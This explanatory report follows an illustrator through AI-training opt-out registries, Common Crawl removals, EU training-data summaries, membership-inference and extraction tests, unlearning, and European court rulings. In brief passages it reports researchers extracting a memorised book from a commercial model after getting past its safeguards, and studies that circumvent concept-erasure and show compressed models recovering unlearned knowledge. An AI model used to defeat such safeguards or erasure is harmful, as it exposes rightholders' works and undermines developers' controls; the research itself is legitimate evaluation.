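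Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer. They help less with separate works that look alike, such as two photographers' pictures of a heron against a pale sky.

### Spawning's registry

The artist Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon founded Spawning in September 2022. Its website, Have I Been Trained, let people search LAION-5B, a source of training data for Stability AI's Stable Diffusion image generators, and mark the images they wanted left out. That December, Stability AI agreed to honour these requests when training Stable Diffusion 3, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*.

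The deadline passed on 3 March 2023, and Spawning announced 80 million opted-out works. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people had opted out a little over 40,000 of these individually through the website, or about one in 2,000. The other 79 million or more came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as the picture agency Shutterstock. Nearly all of these reached the registry as delegated consent or as a company's decision about its own catalogue.

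The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts the opt-outs at about 3% of the more than two billion images used for Stable Diffusion. They are closer to 1% of the almost 6 billion images in LAION-5B. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI* points out that artists had to upload their images one at a time and then opt out each result separately. At one minute per copy, the illustrator would need 50 hours to opt out her 3,000 copies, assuming the search found them all. But she could at least opt out copies on other people's sites.

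Stability AI appears to have kept its promise. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reports that the company removed registered images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, Stable Cascade. Spawning ran the registry and was Stability AI's partner, and it did not say how many images were removed; the 80 million figure is the number of requests. Dead links or other filters would probably have excluded some of the requested images anyway, and unregistered copies at other addresses would have stayed in.

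Keller writes that Spawning discontinued the registry and ai.txt after apparently ceasing operations in summer 2025. Some of its work may have continued after that, since *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a catalogue entry, records a new feature on Have I Been Trained in September 2025 and describes the site as under maintenance. Even so, neither the illustrator nor a developer checking a new dataset can rely on the registry now. Few news publishers had adopted ai.txt, and IPTC's */ai.txt* found the file on 4 of 502 publishers' sites.

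Keller also points out that when the European Commission consulted in December 2025 on which opt-out methods developers should respect, it relied on a study from the previous May that still included both of Spawning's tools. People who had registered with them could not automatically transfer their refusals to another list, because no successor existed.

### Forms run by the companies themselves

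A developer can also keep its own list of refusals. In September 2023 OpenAI opened a form where artists could ask it to leave particular images out of future training. They had to submit each image with a description, and OpenAI suggested that people with many images on their own sites block GPTBot instead. Because OpenAI both kept the list and trained the models, it was clear who would use the list, but an entry had no effect on other developers' training.

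In May 2024 OpenAI announced a much more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which would let creators and rightholders say which works they owned and whether OpenAI could train on them. The company planned to use machine learning to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video, so the developer, rather than the creator, would have had to find copies. It set a deadline of 2025.

OpenAI missed its deadline for Media Manager, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI failed to deliver the opt-out tool it promised by 2025*. A former employee told the outlet that the project had not been a priority and that they could not recall anyone working on it. Fred von Lohmann, a member of the legal team who had worked on it, had become a part-time consultant in October 2024. OpenAI had given no update on the tool's progress. The shared robots.txt token that OpenAI backed in October 2026 does much less than Media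 Manager was meant to do, because it covers web addresses rather than individual works.

Large social platforms register objections by account. In spring 2025, before Meta began training on European adults' public posts, it notified Facebook and Instagram users in the EU and linked to an objection form. It did not offer American users the same choice. Because Meta trained only on public posts, an illustrator could also keep new drawings out by making her account private, but she would lose the audience she was posting for. Her objection applied only to her own account, so it did not cover the heron if a fan reposted it from a public account.

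These forms make the first job of a registry easier, because the platform already knows who controls an account. ArtStation and DeviantArt, which introduced their own opt-out settings, have the same advantage. But controlling an account does not prove that the holder owns every picture in it.

### The Human Consent Registry

The most prominent registry now open, the Human Consent Registry, started with actors, and its first entries covered people's identities. The actor Cate Blanchett and three co-founders launched the nonprofit behind it, RSL Media, on 12 May 2026 and opened the registry on 23 June. The nonprofit has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation because its old name suggested a licensing organisation. That name came from Really Simple Licensing, which attaches terms to a web address. The foundation's standard instead applies to "the underlying work, identity, character,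 or mark itself", as quoted by Venable.

The standard covers four areas:

- creative works, such as songs, films, books and art
- identity, which includes name, image, likeness, voice and movement
- fictional characters and their distinctive traits
- marks, such as logos

In each area a person chooses "allowed", "allowed with terms" or "prohibited". The terms can include payment, credit or a requirement to ask first.

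Registration is free for individuals. The form asks for a name, a profession and a way to confirm identity, such as a website or social media account, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*. At launch only people in the United States and the European Union could use it, and Gizmodo warned that they were handing a lot of personal data to a third party. People can also register through an agent, guild or manager. This could save an actor some work, but it also means an outsider can't tell from an entry whether the actor made the choice personally.

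In June, people could register only their identities. Works, characters and marks were to follow soon, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). The foundation's website now also invites people to set permissions for their creative works, so the illustrator should check whether she can already register drawings. RSL Media's *About RSL* describes a plan to give every work a digital ID that records its owner, the permitted uses and how to credit and pay the creator. A developer can use that ID only if something links it to the file they have, and the copy on the fan's board has no ID attached.

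No AI developer has publicly agreed to check the registry before training or generating a likeness. The supporters listed on the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* page are well-known actors, a director, a producer, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition. Flawless, which makes AI tools for films, endorsed the launch without promising to check the registry. The foundation's website describes AI systems checking the registry before they use protected material, but names none that do. Nobody seems to have measured whether an entry has changed what any model trained on or produced.

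An entry may still help in a dispute. Newman (2026), in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, reports that the registry would create timestamped records that rightholders and regulators could use as evidence. Venable agrees that an entry documents a person's wishes, but adds that it gives them no new right to sue. Venable also expects some pressure to grant permission, since a company that controls distribution could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment. "Allowed with terms" would then record a concession in a contract more than a free choice, as when a young actor changes her entry from red to yellow to get a part.

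### The EU's plans for a public list

A registry run by a public body would be less likely than Spawning's to close for lack of money. As of December 2026, the EUIPO does not run an opt-out registry. According to Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary, the office's 2025 study found none of the existing opt-out methods ideal, mainly because they lack enforcement. Temmink's (2025) slides on the office's plans mention technical support for a federated database, which would link several separate lists.

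A European Commission study has since found that an EU-wide registry is technically feasible. Preiss (2026) reported on 14 July in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the study recommends starting with a pilot. A central search tool would connect industry or national bodies, which would handle the registrations.

This design has a practical advantage because collecting societies, which license works for their members and pay them royalties, already hold records of who made what. They could vouch for a songwriter much more easily than a new website could. But an illustrator who doesn't belong to one would need a national office that accepts her directly. A search tool is also limited by the lists it searches. If one body records titles and another records file fingerprints, a developer with an unlabelled picture can match it only against the second.

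### Who should bear the cost of mistakes

Developers reasonably worry about false claims. If anyone can register a picture, someone can block training on work they don't own, or claim a painting that has been in the public domain for a century. Checking every entry would require staff and a way to settle disputes. Matching near-copies of registered images also introduces errors, and across billions of images even a tiny error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

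Creators such as Newton-Rex answer that registries, like other opt-outs, put the work on the wrong people. The illustrator would have to enter her pictures in every registry and keep each one up to date, without pay. The job is so large because developers chose to train on billions of works. They also have the equipment for it, as CommonPool's curators downloaded their images anyway to filter them.

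The creators have the better argument about scale, at least for addresses and exact fingerprints, because software can compare those quickly and with almost no false matches. Near matching is harder, and a false match can exclude the work of another artist who wanted it included, so a registry that uses near matching needs a quick way to correct mistakes.

The proof a registry should demand depends on how much harm a false entry can do. If an illustrator wrongly refuses training on someone else's picture, the developer loses one image among billions, and the real owner can ask for a correction. If a stranger wrongly marks her own picture "allowed", or claims the payment for it, she can lose both her choice and her money. A list of refusals can therefore accept fairly light proof, but a list that also records permissions, as the Human Consent Registry does, needs much stricter checks.

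False claims of ownership are a weak argument for preferring an opt-out to an opt-in. Developers who had to ask first would still need to know whom to ask, and a fraudster could sell them a licence for someone else's work.

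## Finding out whether a refused work was used anyway

By now the illustrator has blocked the training crawlers and registered whatever a registry will accept. Neither step affects copies of the heron that other people made before she refused. Those copies are still in their archives and on their disks, and developers can go on training on them.

### Why a refusal misses older copies

Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it fetches a page, as Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. Its archive goes back to 2008, and site owners began refusing in large numbers only in mid-2023, so about fifteen years of crawls predate nearly all refusals. Developers also filter the archive into smaller datasets that circulate separately, such as FineWeb-Edu, a selection of pages that a classifier rated as educational. Common Crawl has put a second copy of its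 April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Deleting a work from one of these places leaves it in the others.

When a dataset is a list of links, as LAION-5B is, taking down a linked file stops only later downloads. The list's maker can also remove links, as LAION did in August 2024 when it released a version of LAION-5B without 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images. People who already had the old list could still use it.

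Developers also get data from third parties. The New York Times and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Taking a dataset offline doesn't remove the copies developers already have. In August 2024 the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN forced the withdrawal of a dataset made from tens of thousands of books, news sites and film subtitles. BREIN's director could not tell whether AI companies had already used it, according to the Reuters report quoted in Dissent's *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (2024).

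Finally, a finished model keeps what it learned, and developers often build the next model on top of it. This happens even when developers take refusals seriously, as with Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public universities. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes checking new training data against robots.txt, including pages crawled before the owner refused. But the developers started from the 2025 models instead of from scratch. If a site refused in early 2026, its pages would be missing from the new data, but whatever the 2025 model had learned from them would remain.

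### What Common Crawl does with a removal request

A site owner can ask Common Crawl to delete pages it has already collected. On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic reported that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still available in the archive, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove the Times articles and had confirmed a request to remove the Danish ones. The magazine said the organisation appeared to be lying to publishers.

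Common Crawl's director answered the same day. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, denied lying and explained that the archive's files use a format called WARC, and that editing them after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl therefore leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools.

So a "no captures" result in the index can mean either that Common Crawl never had the heron or that it has the heron and has hidden the entry. Skrenta concedes that the result doesn't confirm a removal. A developer who downloads the files in bulk doesn't need the search tool, so hiding an entry there does little to keep the page out of training.

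On the same day, BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles at BREIN's request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. BREIN and Skrenta may have meant different things by "removal". If the files cannot be changed, Common Crawl could only have hidden the articles and stopped collecting new ones.

American publishers have since rejected the explanation. In a letter of 29 April 2026, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, the News Media Alliance (2026) complained that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier without result. It also quoted Common Crawl's terms, which reserve a right to remove any content at any time. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that its members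 understood that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying and later said that the cost of the technical work prevented it. If cost is the obstacle, Common Crawl could rewrite the files, and the dispute is about who should pay. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. His message to users that week, *Q2 2026 Update*, mentioned further work on the public list of opt-outs but not deletion.

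That list now includes more than 900 news sites under the News/Media Alliance's entry alone. The Alliance objects that the list records requests to be left out of crawls but includes no instruction to avoid the older pages. By its count, more than 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024 came from leading AI companies, data brokers or people close to them. Skrenta says AI companies' donations are a small fraction of what the archive needs to operate and buy no influence.

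Common Crawl has a case for leaving old files alone. Researchers who study language or the history of the web need the archive to stay the same, or nobody can repeat their work. Publishers' fear of AI is already harming other archives. Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local American news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access, according to Karl Bode in a June 2026 Techdirt article. Still, an archive could keep a complete copy for researchers and give everyone else one without the refused pages. The News/Media Alliance asks for less in one respect, since it would also accept terms of use that forbid AI training, but it wants the pages deleted as well.

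### Looking the work up in an open dataset

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can check whether it includes a particular work. A writer can search the web addresses for her own site, then search the text for a distinctive sentence, because other sites may have republished her work. For a picture, she would compare addresses and image fingerprints.

Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu every document whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, then looked for runs of 50 consecutive words or word fragments that also appeared on nytimes.com. The filter removed only about a quarter of the documents containing such runs, reducing their share from 0.354% to 0.267%. The rest remained mostly because other sites had republished the newspaper's text.

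To show that a particular model trained on the heron, the illustrator needs to find it in a dataset and also needs the developer's statement that it used that version of the dataset and didn't filter the heron out first. Apertus's developers publish all of this, including the filtering code. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so this method isn't available for the most widely used models.

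### The summaries that the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. The requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply.

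| Source of the data | What the template asks for | What the illustrator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones | Whether there is a dataset she can search |
| Websites the developer scraped | Its crawlers' names, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Probably whether it scraped ArtStation, but not which pages |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed works from rightholders, and a general description of other purchases | Very little |
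| Users' data and AI-generated data | Whether it used them, and from which services or models | Whether her uploads to one of its own products may be included |

Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large host such as ArtStation would probably appear in any list for an image model, but the illustrator's own site, with 500 pictures, almost certainly would not. Still, if the stated collection period ended before she first posted the heron, the developer's own crawler can't have taken it.

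The template also has a section where the developer describes what it did to respect refusals. This description doesn't list the sites the developer excluded, so an outsider has nothing to compare it with.

The 2025 release of Apertus included documentation that follows the template. Apertus is a poor test of the template, because its developers had already published the sources, versions and licences of all their data. For a closed model, the summary may be the only public account of the training data. The illustrator would learn from it which websites the company visited, but seldom whether the company took her work.

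A bill in California, AB 412, would go further and make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, some registrations include no public copy, and ownership details online are often missing or wrong. This is a strong objection to requiring a list of copyrighted works, but a much weaker one to requiring a list of web addresses, because a developer can publish where it got each file without knowing who owns it. Apertus's team effectively does this for its open datasets.

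### What a lawsuit can uncover

A court can make a developer disclose far more than a summary contains. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. When authors sued Anthropic in a case that was later settled, discovery showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, so the authors did not have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

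Searching the training data itself can be slow. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs' lawyers examine its data on machines it controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one machine, apparently by accident, after the plaintiffs' team had spent more than 150 hours searching.

Courts often keep such records confidential, so what one case uncovers may not help anyone outside it. A creator also needs reasonable grounds for suing before she can see the evidence. An illustrator working alone is unlikely to get that far unless she joins a group action.

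### Testing the model itself

A creator without access to the training data can test the model using membership inference, which looks for signs that the model was trained on a particular work. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can feed it a passage and measure how well it predicts the words that actually follow. Unusually good predictions suggest that the passage was in the training data. For an image generator, the tester adds noise to a picture and measures how well the model restores it.

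A model can predict a text well without having trained on the text itself, because it is full of stock phrases or because other people quoted it. A stronger test is to train similar models with and without the work and compare them, but this is expensive.

Such a test has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of unused works it flags, and a detection rate, which is the share of used works it correctly flags. Suppose an artists' association tests 10,000 works, 200 of which a developer used. The test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%.

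- Used works flagged: 200 × 50% = 100
- Unused works flagged: 9,800 × 1% = 98
- Total flags: 198, of which 98 are wrong

Almost half of the flags are wrong, although the test correctly classifies 99% of the unused works. It also misses 100 works that the developer used. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many works the developer used, which the association doesn't know.

| Works used, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
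|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 200 | 100 | 98 | 49% |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The association might do better to ask whether the developer used any of the works. If it had used none, the test should flag about 100 of the 10,000, give or take 20. Finding 198 would be very strong evidence that the developer used some, even though no single artist could rely on the flag on her own work.

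That reasoning fails if the false-alarm rate is really 2%, because the test would then flag about 200 works that nobody had used. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr made this problem central to their 2025 conference paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To measure the false-alarm rate properly, a tester would need the same model trained without the works in question, and only the developer could make one. Testers usually substitute newer texts that the model can't have seen, but these differ from the older ones in other ways. In 2024 Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that on several published benchmarks, simple methods that ignored the model, such as looking at dates in the text, separated used from unused texts better than the membership tests did.

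Even with the expensive comparison models, the tests are only modestly accurate. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many models of up to a billion parameters and ran one of the strongest known tests on them. In realistic conditions, given one used and one unused text, the test picked the used one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A court should give such a result little weight as evidence that a particular work was used.

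Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence, one of which a writer must prepare before publishing an essay. The writer generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in the page. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than the other 999, the chance of this happening without training on the essay is one in 1,000, however the model otherwise behaves. But a model may not learn a string that appears only once in its training data, and the method can't be used for work that is already online.

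The other is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which it could hardly do by chance. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that the models tested had not memorised most books. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, and only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Extracting a long passage is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though the model may have learned it from someone else's copy. A failed attempt is very little evidence that the work wasn't used, especially if the work is obscure.

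Developers can also make this evidence rarer without using fewer works. The software that trained both versions of Apertus skips a random subset of words when it corrects the model's predictions, which prevents the model from memorising passages verbatim. This protects authors from having their texts reproduced but also removes their best proof that the texts were used.

### What removal can mean

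If the illustrator shows that a developer used the heron, she will probably want it taken out. The developer's easiest option is to filter its next dataset. *Apertus* (2025) describes applying sites' current robots.txt files to web pages collected from 2013 to 2024, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. As Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* observes, this filtering still keeps everything that nobody refused, whereas the makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch model, decline to train on the open web at all.

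Leaving out refused pages seems to do a model little harm. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without those pages, and average scores on general knowledge tests were 42.5% with them and 42.8% without. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%. Performance fell in specialised areas, especially medicine, where major publishers had refused. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones, but it weakens the claim that developers need pages whose owners refused after the crawl.

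Filtering works much less well for pictures. Xu and colleagues applied the text rule to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their images, and it removed about 2%. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt was in their records would have removed about 96%, so the rule let through many images from sites whose wishes nobody had checked. They consider this kind of filtering technically impossible for datasets that record only where an image file is hosted, because the host isn't the owner.

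Retraining a model from scratch on filtered data is the only method that reliably removes a work's influence, provided the filter catches every copy. It is also extremely expensive. The Apertus team trained its first models on 15 trillion tokens, then trained the next version on 2 to 4 trillion more, partly to avoid starting again. No developer is likely to retrain a large model to remove one work, though it could leave that work out of the next model it trains from scratch.

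Unlearning is the cheaper alternative. The developer adjusts a finished model so that it performs badly on the unwanted content and, ideally, as well as before on everything else. It is hard to tell whether the content is gone or the model has only stopped producing it. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?*, a 2025 conference paper, tested models after unlearning by compressing them, a routine step that stores their numbers less precisely so that they run on cheaper machines. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models showed on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards, because compression rounded away most of the small adjustments.

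Image generators have the same weakness. In a 2023 study, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues examined seven methods for erasing a concept, such as an artist's style, from a model. For every method, they found unusual inputs that made the model produce erased concepts.

Leaving material out from the start holds up better than treating a model after training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text on biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as models treated after training. But they filtered out a whole subject, which is a different task from removing one picture that resembles thousands of others.

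An artist negotiating a remedy can ask to see the filtered list of files and have someone she trusts check that her pictures are not on it. Unlearning leaves no such list, so she would have to test the model again, and failing to find the heron would not prove that it was gone.

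## Enforcing a training refusal in law

If the illustrator can show that a developer copied the heron for training after she refused, her legal options depend mostly on where she sues. Under EU law, her refusal can make the copying unlawful. American courts ask whether the copying was fair use, and the fair use statute doesn't mention refusals. British and Australian law have no exception that covers commercial training, so in principle a developer who copies the heron there needs her permission even if she has said nothing.

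### Article 4 and the duty to look for refusals

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including for profit, if they have lawful access to them and the rightholder has not refused. This refusal is legally called a reservation of rights.

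Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to have reserved the use "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible means. Germany's version is stricter because it requires machine-readable form, which the directive gives only as an example. If the reservation is valid, the developer loses the exception and needs a licence. If it is missing or defective, the developer may copy the work without a licence or payment.

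The AI Act adds a duty that applies even if nobody sues. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. The Act's preamble extends this to models trained outside the EU. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026, but the Act does not give the illustrator a share of a fine or a right to claim damages.

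A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out what compliance involves. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- write down a copyright policy and keep it current
- stay out of known piracy sites and leave paywalls and similar barriers alone when they crawl
- use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals
- take steps to stop their models producing infringing copies
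- name a contact for rightholders and deal with their complaints

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The complaints contact required by the copyright chapter is probably the cheapest remedy an individual creator has in any country, though the company decides the complaint. The copyright chapter is weaker in cases like the heron's, because its promises about crawling apply to crawlers that the company runs or has others run for it, and barely cover datasets that somebody else assembled for their own reasons.

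The Code also leaves open which signals besides robots.txt a company must read. The Commission's December 2025 consultation is meant to produce a list of protocols that model developers would have to respect (Open Future, *LAION Round 2*, 2025), but the list is unfinished. Google had argued at a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting that robots.txt is the obvious choice, partly because anyone can check whether it lets a crawler visit a page. Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that requiring companies to follow ineffective mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive.

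A list would at least show the illustrator which notices the large companies must look for. It would not settle what counts as a valid reservation, because courts interpret Article 4(3) themselves. Most of the cases so far have depended on that question.

### Kneschke v LAION

In the second half of 2021 LAION, the German nonprofit behind the LAION-5B dataset, downloaded a preview of a photograph by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. LAION's software kept the link only if the picture matched its caption. The agency's site banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a reprint of a court press release. Kneschke asked for an injunction to stop the copying.

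The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 and ordered him to pay the costs. It applied the research exception, which has no opt-out. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court treated building a free public dataset as non-commercial even if companies later use it commercially.

The judges also commented on Article 4, although they did not need it to decide the case. They suggested that a ban written in ordinary prose might be machine-readable, since language models can now read prose. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) objected that the court had overlooked that LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021, before such models were widely available.

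The Hamburg appeal court addressed that objection on 10 December 2025, when it rejected Kneschke's appeal. It ruled that comparing a picture with its caption is text and data mining, so it did not have to decide whether training a model also counts. The general exception therefore applied unless someone had validly reserved the rights.

The court's view of who must make the reservation helped Kneschke. Because he had used an agency to exploit his pictures, the agency's reservation counted as his, according to the court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). This reasoning could help other creators whose work is on someone else's site, if they chose that site to market it. It would be harder to apply to a shop that printed the heron on mugs without asking, or to a platform default that nobody noticed.

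Kneschke lost because of the form of the reservation, which software had to be able to interpret well enough to leave out the protected content automatically. The court judged this by the technology of 2021, and he had not shown that software could then interpret the agency's prose that well. The wording made this harder because it banned bots without mentioning data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered that use. As Open Future notes, the ruling has little bearing on the same sentence on a website today, and a court might well decide differently on a download made in 2025.

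The appeal court also upheld the research exception, so Kneschke has to overcome two defences. Even a perfect robots.txt would not have helped him against the research exception.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and that the question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large quantities of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*.

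Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for a decision, but that may not end the case. Koch said at the hearing that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice and would rule on the photograph after receiving its answer. The federal court could also decide on the research exception alone, without ruling on the question of form.

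### Amsterdam, Copenhagen and Munich

In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, Dutch news publishers sued a media-monitoring service that collected their articles for its clients. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4(3) does not require a particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to find and process a reservation in practice. The publishers' robots.txt disallowed several AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot, but did not mention HowardsHome. The court found no valid reservation against HowardsHome.

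In the five countries that Lawenda surveyed, between 20% and 42% of the sites that refused by blocking crawlers in robots.txt named only one company's crawlers. On the Amsterdam court's reasoning, a different developer could say that those sites' owners never refused it.

Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous in October 2025. According to Open Future's summary, it accepted that a ban on scraping in a public policy page could be an appropriate reservation. Neither this case nor the Amsterdam one involved AI training. The dispute over refusals written in prose also affects few sites. Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries refuse in their terms of service.

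A Munich court questioned whether Article 4 covers training. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because its models had memorised and reproduced lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled for GEMA. The headnotes of LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) state that the German exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. The court also treated text that a model has memorised as a copy, even if it exists only as numbers spread across the model.

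If other courts follow Munich, a creator whose work a model has memorised would not need a reservation, because no exception would protect the developer anyway. This would help a songwriter whose lyrics a model reproduces in full on request, but it would help the illustrator much less, because an image model is more likely to produce a similar heron than a copy of hers.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

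The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a July 2023 article, on a Hungarian news site run by Like Company, reporting that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary, and the answer gave the dimensions of a special pool that the article never mentioned. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company says that Google used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer questions. The company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

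A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the court heard the case in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the court, which has begun deliberating.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also considered that training is not an online use of a press publication. He added, for completeness, that the data mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional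 (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports two limits that he placed on this permission. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection, and they must respect reservations. He named robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable ways to make a reservation, and thought that terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. He pointed rightholders who want to check compliance to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires, but these summaries rarely identify a single creator's work.

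On form, the rulings and the opinion compare as follows.

| Source | What the site had | Did it count as a reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | A ban on bots in a picture agency's terms | Perhaps, in a remark that did not decide the case |
| Amsterdam District Court, late 2024 | A robots.txt naming a few AI crawlers | Not against a company it did not name |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | A ban on scraping in a public policy page | It could |
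| Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | The same agency's terms | No, for a download in 2021 |
| Advocate General, November 2026 | No particular site | robots.txt and Google-Extended, yes; terms of use, if crawlers reliably understand them |

Critics of the permission argue that lawmakers wrote the exception in 2019 for software that finds patterns in data, and did not intend it to cover products that compete with the works they were trained on. EU law also allows a copyright exception only in special cases, where it does not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar concluded that training as a rule passes this test. The argument that training fails is stronger where owners cannot refuse effectively, since the opt-out does much to make the exception tolerable for them.

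The Advocate General's advice on live answers is more favourable to publishers. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, because the press publishers' right protects only the way an article expresses them. Google could infringe if Gemini got around a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if its answer followed the wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Like Company's dolphin example does not appear to meet that test, according to Rijo. The Advocate General also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to chatbots reusing articles they leave freely available.

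Under his approach, a rightholder's silence permits developers to train on an article but does not license them to reuse it in a live answer. The difference comes from the statute, which lets developers mine works unless rightholders refuse.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A refusal gives a rights holder bargaining power only if the developer needs the work or fears the consequences of using it. A large newspaper's work might meet that condition, but a single illustrator's almost certainly does not.

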